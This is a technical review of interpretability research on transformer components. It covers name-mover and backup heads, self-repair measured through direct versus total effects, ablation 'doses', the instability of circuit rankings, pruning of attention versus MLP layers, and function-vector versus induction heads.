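1. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Mary" and signal that the name has already appeared. Induction heads send the same signal by another route, with help from previous-token heads, which copy information about a name to the token after it.
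2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns later heads away from "Mary".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "John", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head). To check their role, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and found the five tokens with the highest logits. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it's wrong.

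The seventh group, the backup name movers, doesn't normally move the name to the output, but takes over when the regular name movers are gone. Measuring the regular name movers only by ablation therefore underestimates their influence, and an experimenter who studies only the intact model will miss the backups. MLP layers may have a similar problem. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all the later ones together made it fail.

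### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

To say how much a backup hides, we need two measures of the same head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If $C_i$ is what component $i$ adds at the last position, and $w_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of the correct next token $y$, then the direct effect of the component is

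$$\mathrm{DE}_i = w_y \cdot C_i$$

This treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling. The total effect is the change in the logit when we replace the component's output and let every later layer recompute. (The "indirect effect" of the previous section is a total effect in this sense. There, "indirect" refers to the route from the prompt through the head to the output.) Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

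$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In their example, a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct logit. After resample ablation, its direct effect is close to zero, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE} \approx -0.5$. But the logit falls by only 0.2, so the model has made up $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of the head's contribution. An ablation score would rank this head equal to one that contributes 0.2 and has no backup.

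The 0.3 is a net figure. Some later components may have done worse because they relied on the head, in which case others must have made up more than 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the total and direct effects of every layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

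McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though the compensation is only partial on average. Because they ablated whole attention layers, their results don't show that single heads have backups. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, would encourage a model to develop backups, but it can't explain the effect here because this model was trained without it.

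Rushing and Nanda ablated each head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of ordinary text from the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens the model recovered almost nothing, and on others it did better without the head.

Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. When a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing downstream except the normalisation,

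$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02 (my numbers). The first term is $+0.24$ and the second $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in length therefore offsets almost half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. The size of the ratio also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation and for all of them under zero ablation.

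Rushing and Nanda also found that small sets of MLP neurons contribute to self-repair. These neurons normally erase part of what an earlier head wrote. When the head's output is removed, they have less to erase, which looks like repair. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

### Counterweights and the dose of an ablation

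Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were coupled to the ablated signal all along, with a fixed strength. For example, a negative name mover pushes down the name that the name movers push up. If we remove the name movers, it pushes that name down less, so the answer recovers a little without any component switching on.

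A plain ablation can't test this, because it gives only one measurement. A component that switches on when the signal disappears and one that responds in proportion to the signal may look the same at that point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the size of the intervention. They pair each statement $x$ with a version $x'$ that has the opposite truth value and is otherwise worded identically. If a unit has activation $a(x)$ on one and $a(x')$ on the other, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to the value $v$ is a dose of

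$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

The intact model has $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$ the unit no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value it would have for the opposite statement.

If a unit's activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, again with invented numbers, the midpoint is 9 and zeroing the unit is a dose of $2 \times 9 / (-2) = -9$. The experimenter meant to delete the signal but instead reversed it, at nine times its original strength. If the activations were 9.5 and 8.5, the dose would be $-18$. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can also be far from zero when the two activations are close together.

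The main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) on true-or-false judgements. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to various doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the contribution of a unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

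$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The slope was steeper when the core's output weights aligned more closely with the unit's input weights, and this alignment can be calculated without running the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

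This is good evidence that the response is graded. It is weaker evidence that the compensating components oppose the signal in the intact model, because a negative slope doesn't imply that. For example, a unit with $\mathrm{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 2 at $\lambda = 0$, as a backup head would. The examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one from each model, do oppose the verdict when the model is intact. The one in Gemma moved from $-2.1$ to $+3.9$ as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. But other units described as counterweights may just be backups that come in gradually.

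The ratio of counterweights to relays won't generalise, because the units were selected for having output weights that point towards words for truth or falsity. Most of the evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. I don't think the two figures conflict, because swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a matched statement need not reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text usually does. Under either account, the damage from ablating a head is a poor measure of what the head contributes in the intact model.

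### How stable the rankings are

Self-repair distorts a head's score even when we measure it perfectly. A ranking may also change with the prompts, the scoring method or the training run. Studies of these changes usually compare two lists of heads with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-ten lists with five heads in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

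In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether prompts for the same task share a circuit and whether that circuit differs from those for other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and a task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits.

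| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse across prompts | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

EAP-IG is the refined version of attribution patching described in the previous section, and RelP replaces EAP-IG's gradient with a different backward signal. When the units were heads and MLP layers, a task's circuit was easy to find again but hardly specific to the task, since ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but hard to find again.

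The result is weaker evidence about heads than it seems, because MLP layers made up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. So the result doesn't contradict Bair and colleagues' finding of task-specific heads, especially as they had filtered out the universal ones.

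The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

Scores also vary with the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. They then resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search on each sample. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters).

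With a spread of half the mean, the standard error of an average over 100 prompts would be only 5% of its value, so the spread alone isn't alarming. The instability probably comes more from the cutoff, since many connections have nearly equal scores and small errors determine which ones make it. Méloux and colleagues say they can't rule out this explanation. Rankings of whole heads may also be more stable than their results for connections, because each head has many connections.

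One of their stronger comparisons used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about which year comes later. Two settings of the same search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared few connections (a Jaccard index of 0.09). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Different circuits can therefore reproduce the model's answers about equally well.

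Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two variants of a small transformer that predicts steps in synthetic proofs. One was dense, and the other was trained with three quarters of its weights held at zero. They ablated and patched each of the 1,024 heads separately on nine tasks. Whether heads were ranked by ablation or by patching, the two variants' top-ten lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.00585, compared with 0.0053 expected for random lists. The variants would get 0.00585 if they shared one top-ten head on one task and none on the other eight ($\tfrac{1}{19} \div 9 = 0.00585$).

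We can learn little from this about rankings within one model. If we renumbered the heads in a layer, along with their weights, the model would compute exactly the same function. A head's number therefore means nothing outside the checkpoint in which it was measured, and two training runs may put the same job in differently numbered heads. Sheng and Fu show a pair of examples in which the variants follow the same broad path from reading to writing with different components.

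They also ranked heads by how many connections each had in the extracted circuit, which initially gave an index of 0.67. But many heads were tied, and the code broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both variants. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.03.

### When removal and recovery disagree

Since ablation and patching fail in different ways, one remedy is to select heads on both. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, do this for sets of heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the other way round, and measured how far the change in counts shifts the model's preference between two answer words. Call this shift $\Delta$. A set $H$ gets one score for removal and one for recovery:

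$$\mathrm{shrink}(H) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \mathrm{match}(H) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the shift that remains after zeroing the heads, and $\Gamma$ is the shift that appears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from the other count. The shrink and match scores each have a maximum of 1, and match falls if patching overshoots. The search adds one head at a time to improve the average of the two scores. It stops when shrink reaches 0.85 and match reaches 0.70, or when it has selected 12 heads.

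When all the Bs came first, a single head was enough, with a shrink of 0.91 and a match of 0.97. When all the Cs came first, the 12 heads from the joint search removed 65.5% of the shift and had a match of 0.759. Another 12 heads, chosen by a sensitivity score alone, removed 70.4% but had a match of 0.648. Which set matters more therefore depends on the test, and neither set reached the threshold for removal. The differences are modest and come from one fixed pair of prompts, so they have no error bars.

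The joint search did find heads that matter outside the symbolic prompts. Li and colleagues selected eight heads on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers, then zeroed them while the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states more of them supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Zeroing eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points. The transfer is therefore partial, and the shared heads may help to write "yes" or "no" rather than to weigh evidence. Sets of eight heads also transferred unreliably between symbol orders. Their match on a different order ranged from 0.89 to $-0.84$, and at $-0.84$ patching left the model further from the target than no patch.

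### What a claim about a head should include

If someone claims that a particular head is important for a behaviour, I would want to see the following:

- The exact checkpoint, the prompts and the token position at which they intervened.
- The replacement they used for the head's output, and preferably results for several doses. An effect that appears only under zero ablation may come from a huge overshoot.
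- The direct effect next to the total effect. If the direct effect is much larger, they should ablate the head together with its likely backups.
- Results for both removal and recovery, with random heads from the same layers as a control.
- The damage to unrelated tasks, since a head that everything needs says little about one behaviour.
- The head's place in the ranking when they resample the prompts, and the rule for ties. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples before one calls a circuit stable.

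Resampling a ranking of single heads takes almost no compute. Researchers who have saved each head's score on each prompt can average the scores over different samples of prompts without running the model again. Testing for backup heads takes more compute because it involves groups of heads, and there are too many possible groups to try more than the most plausible ones.

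## Removing attention compared with removing MLP layers

A search limited to attention heads can't show whether heads matter more than MLP layers. Research on model compression offers better evidence because it tests removing both. To make a model smaller or faster, engineers prune it by deleting parts, then measure how well the rest performs. In most language models, they can delete far more attention layers than MLP layers before performance suffers, but the opposite is true of models trained for document search.

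### Early results on pruning heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in two trained models. One translated English into French, using an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. The other was BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

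"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports what happened when a translation model's attention layers were reduced, one layer at a time, to their single best head. One head was enough in most layers. But when the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence was reduced this way, the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

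To prune the whole model, they ranked heads by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\, A_h(x)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \,\right|$$

where $A_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. This is the average size of the attribution-patching estimate for replacing the head's output with zero. Without retraining, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped noticeably. After that it fell sharply. Almost any head was dispensable alone, but the models needed most of them together, as one would expect if heads back each other up.

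Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further. They attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of a translation model, penalised the expected number of open gates, and kept training the encoder. From English to Russian, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and on film subtitles four were enough to stay within 0.25. Heads with a recognisable function were pruned last. Some of these attend to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, and others link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object.

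The encoder could adapt while the gates closed, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions of the removed ones. The experiment shows that ten heads can be enough, but the original encoder may have relied on more.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces this mixture of vital and useless heads in a small theoretical model. If a layer has $H$ heads and the data has $F$ hidden features, one can prune about $H - F$ heads, leaving roughly one per feature. The result holds for variants of softmax that weaken the attention of irrelevant heads, so it may not carry over to ordinary transformers. But it illustrates why a high share of prunable heads is little evidence of how important the rest are.

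### How researchers rank whole layers

In large language models, researchers more often remove whole attention or MLP layers. The residual stream then passes the gap unchanged, which is the same as zero ablation of the layer. To choose which layers to remove, they usually run the model on some ordinary text and measure how much each layer changes the stream. If $x_t$ is the stream at token $t$ before the layer and $u_t$ is what the layer adds, the importance score over $T$ tokens is one minus the average cosine similarity between input and output:

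$$\mathrm{Imp} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{x_t\cdot(x_t+u_t)}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_t+u_t\|}$$

In *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) measured the length of the attention output relative to the residual stream in a 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, and 0.08 in the last. If the output is perpendicular to the stream, these ratios correspond to importance scores of 0.42, 0.04 and 0.003. They attribute the decline to deep attention layers learning during training to suppress their own output. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) also reports that deeper layers change the stream less in two Llama 2 models, except for the last layer, which changes it the most.

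The score doesn't measure changes in the stream's length. If a layer only doubles the stream, the cosine is 1 and the layer scores zero. Saikumar and Varghese argue that a score near zero means the layer adds almost nothing. That overlooks this case, although the lengths they measured do support their conclusion for that model.

Averaging a layer's score over tokens can hide a large influence on a few of them. Suppose an attention layer scores 0.002 on 99% of tokens and 0.4 on the remaining 1%, where it fetches a name from earlier in the text. Its average is about 0.006, far below that of a layer that scores 0.04 on every token. A pruning method that ranks layers by average score would remove the attention layer early, even though it may be the only layer that can fetch the name.

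### Language models usually need MLP layers more

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites the following average accuracies from He and colleagues, who removed the layers with the lowest scores.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| LLaMA | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

They also cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who tested Mistral on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its accuracy stayed above 0.6 after 12 attention layers were removed, but fell below 0.3 after only four MLP layers were removed. Guessing would give 0.25, since each question has four options.

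An obvious objection is that MLP layers are bigger. In LLaMA-7B, Saikumar and Varghese count about 67 million parameters in an attention layer and 135 million in an MLP layer. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, allow a fairer comparison, because they plot performance against the share of parameters removed. Their method goes as follows:

1. Skip one attention or MLP layer and measure the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.
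2. Repeat this for every layer, and remove the one whose absence gives the lowest perplexity.
3. Measure all the remaining layers again, and continue until the model is small enough.

In Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, removing only attention layers did less damage than removing only MLP layers, up to a pruning ratio of about 17%. Beyond that, removing more attention layers made performance fall sharply, though the larger model could lose more of them before this happened.

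In Llama-2-7B, whose layers are the same size as LLaMA-7B's, 17% of the parameters amounts to about 17 of the 32 attention layers, but only eight or nine MLP layers. Up to that point, removing attention layers did less harm than removing MLP layers, even though about twice as many were removed, so size alone can't explain the difference. The sharp fall afterwards suggests that about half the attention layers are nearly redundant and the other half are vital, at least once the redundant ones are gone.

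Repeating the measurement at each step is important because, as with heads, the effect of removing one layer is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. When Zhong and colleagues measured every layer once and removed the lowest-scoring ones together, the average score for Qwen1.5-14B was 40.8, compared with 60.5 for the step-by-step search at a similar pruning ratio.

Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *ElastiFormer*, removed heads or MLP layers from Gemma-2-2b-it at random instead of ranking them. The model deteriorated faster when they removed MLP layers than when they removed heads, which agrees with the other studies, but a head is a much smaller unit than an MLP layer. Performance also fell at different rates on mathematics problems and on code.

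Removing attention layers can also cause changes that benchmark accuracy doesn't show. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and tested them on eight datasets. Accuracy often changed little while calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse. Explanations often became less faithful too, which they tested by checking whether the words an explanation marks as important affect the model's confidence.

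Some of the accuracy figures are odd. Removing a single attention layer raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 0.623 to 0.780. On another two-way sentiment task, the intact model scored 0.494, no better than guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Average accuracy over such tasks can stay flat even if the model behaves quite differently.

All these studies skip the layer entirely. That is the right test for compression, since the smaller model will run without the layer. It is a weaker test of what the layer contributes, because skipping the layer also removes any constant part of its output. Replacing each removed layer with its average output would require storing only one vector per layer, and would show how much of the damage from removing MLP layers comes from losing that constant.

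### Dense retrievers show the opposite

A dense retriever searches documents by turning the query and each document into a vector, then ranking the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, removed layers from E5-Mistral, a retriever built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the same cosine score as the studies of language models. In a second experiment, they pruned Mistral-7B before training it for retrieval. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over 13 datasets, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

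| Layers removed | E5-Mistral, no further training | Mistral-7B, pruned and then trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 MLP | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 MLP | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole blocks | 12.9 | 52.6 |

Removing 16 of E5-Mistral's 32 attention layers makes it practically useless. Removing 16 MLP layers does less harm, even though they contain about four times as many parameters (2.8 billion compared with 0.7 billion).

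Lei and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task. A language model can often predict the next token from nearby text, whereas a retriever needs attention to gather the meaning of a whole document into one vector. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Retrieval may also be a stricter test than multiple choice, because the model has to distinguish between many documents rather than four options. That could explain why removing layers hurts performance so much, but not why attention becomes more important than the MLP layers.

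Surprisingly, the model retrieves better with 16 whole blocks removed than with only 16 attention layers removed (12.9 against 2.7). This may be because the two methods removed attention from different blocks. It's also likely that some MLP layers make the output worse when their input lacks the attention output they were trained with. In that case, the 2.7 would overstate how much information the missing attention layers carried.

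Training after pruning shrinks the gap between removing 16 attention layers and removing 16 MLP layers from 22.0 points to 1.6. The order stays the same, but training can evidently make up for most of what either type of layer did. A trained model can therefore depend on a component that the task doesn't require.

### The effect on a single behaviour

A benchmark average can't show which component controls a particular behaviour. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied changes of sentence structure, such as turning "She can swim" into "Can she swim?". They zeroed each head and each MLP layer in turn in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and recorded how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Summed over all components, MLP layers accounted for 65% of the effect and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed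 to each kind of change, and no single head was a bottleneck.

The MLP layers had a larger total effect than the attention layers, but attention had more effect per weight. The model has 32 MLP layers and 1,024 heads, so the average MLP layer contributed about 60 times as much as the average head. An MLP layer also has over 100 times as many weights as a head. In total, the MLP layers have about four times as many weights as the attention layers but had less than twice the effect.

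Adding up the effects of separate ablations can also underestimate the combined effect of heads that compensate for each other's removal. The same could happen with MLP layers, but there are far fewer of them to perform overlapping functions. A useful check would be to compare the effect of removing all the attention layers in a range of blocks with that of removing all the MLP layers in the same range.

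### Swapping a layer's output instead of deleting it

A layer may supply information about the particular prompt or something the model needs on every prompt, and deleting the layer doesn't show which. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, try to separate the two by comparing deletion with replacement. They either set a layer's output at the last token of the prompt to zero or replace it with the output from a different prompt that is about equally hard for the model.

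The measure comes from Sobol's sensitivity analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of the variation in an output depends on each input. Let $Y$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. For a layer $g$,

$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

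$$\delta(g) = \mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}}(g) - \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}(g)$$

The mean squared difference between two independent draws of $Y$ is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so an index of 1 means the intervention changes the score as much as picking another prompt at random would. If $\delta$ is positive, the wrong content does more damage than no content, which suggests that the layer carries information about the prompt. If $\delta$ is negative, removing the layer does more damage.

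GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. On factual recall, its first MLP layer ranked 9th of the 24 by zero ablation, 13th by AtP\*, and first by swapping, which replaces a layer's output with its output on another prompt. Swapping this layer's output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it by this measure. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". After Guo and colleagues swapped in the first MLP layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

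They conclude that this layer carries the relation the prompt asks about, because the swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, but only 0.081 when the prompts shared the relation. Sharing the subject lowered it only to 0.172. The pattern was reversed for the attention layer in block 9 (counting from 0), where sharing the subject cut the index from 0.067 to 0.014.

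A simpler explanation for the MLP result may be that the first MLP layer carries the identity of the last word rather than an abstract relation. Because the layer acts so early, its input at the last position depends heavily on the last word. In the Yahoo example, the swap replaces output computed at "by" with output computed at "in". Prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, so swapping between them would change little. Swapping only between prompts with the same last word would distinguish the two explanations.

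The ranking did help find layers sufficient for factual recall. When Guo and colleagues kept only the two layers that ranked highest under swapping (the first MLP layer and the attention layer in block 9) and zeroed the other 22, GPT-2 small retained 70.0% accuracy. Keeping the top two by zero ablation gave 57.4%.

On the name-completion task (IOI), swapping the output of late attention layers, especially in blocks 9 and 10, now did more damage than zeroing it, while $\delta$ became negative for the first MLP layer. The type of layer that ranks highest also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top-ranked layer for factual recall was again in the first block, but it was the attention layer rather than the MLP layer.

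## Heads that carry the task or fetch the answer

When a prompt contains examples of a task, some attention heads carry information about that task to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Other heads fetch a single fact from a long text. Researchers have traced much of each process to a small group of heads, but which heads they identify depends heavily on how they score them.

### In-context learning and induction heads

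A language model given the text "big: small, early: late, hot:" will usually continue with "cold". It infers the task from the examples, without being told to give opposites and without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning.

One possible explanation is the induction head, which repeats whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared. Suppose a story introduces "Marta Quill" and later returns to "Marta", and each name is one token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information about "Marta" to the position of "Quill". At the second "Marta", the induction head attends to "Quill" because the token before it matches the current one. The head then copies "Quill", making it the likely next word.

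This works for any tokens, so researchers can test it on random ones that the model can't have memorised. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first:

$$S_I = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

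A perfect induction head scores 1. The score depends only on which tokens the head attends to, not on what it does with them.

Induction alone can't solve the antonym prompt, because the answer, "cold", doesn't appear in it. At the last colon, an induction head attends to the words that followed the earlier colons and makes "small" and "late" more likely.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues looked for heads that carry the task itself rather than a word to repeat. Their procedure is as follows:

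1. Collect prompts that give several examples of a task and end with a new word, and keep those that the model completes correctly. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Patch each head's average into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, and keep the heads with the largest average indirect effect across tasks.
3. For a given task $t$, add up the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal{A}$. This is the function vector:

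$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

4. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation into French.

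| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test used only words that the models get right when they see ten intact examples. GPT-J's 57.5% is therefore a share of the words it gets right with examples, and is higher than its accuracy on all words would be.

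The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was a word followed by "it usually means", GPT-J gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector triggers computation in later layers and doesn't simply push the model towards certain words.

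They also tried a vector that doesn't depend on heads, the average of the whole residual stream over the task's prompts. Adding it at the same layer of GPT-J gave 9.5% accuracy on prompts without examples, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. Heads are therefore a good place to look for the vector. The result doesn't show that they are a better place to add it, because both interventions add one constant vector to the residual stream.

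A function vector also leaves out heads that work against the answer, since the ranking keeps only heads with a large positive effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tests whether each task-sensitive head supports or suppresses the answer when the examples demonstrate a different rule, and calls the supporting heads writers and the suppressing heads cancellers. Like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, a canceller may have a large influence on the output without being included in a function vector. Function-vector heads also don't seem to be where a model represents a concept independently of the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds almost no overlap between them and the heads that do this best.

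### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models rely more on induction heads or on function-vector heads. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by average indirect effect. The two lists shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

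These percentages are coarse because 2% of heads is about one head in the smallest model and about 20 in a model with 1,024. Random lists would overlap by about 2%, so even one shared head out of 20 is more than expected by chance. The scores are also correlated. In most models, function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

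Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but some induction heads also had high function-vector scores. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Sparing the top induction heads made much less difference, since removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The smallest Pythia model was an exception, where removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

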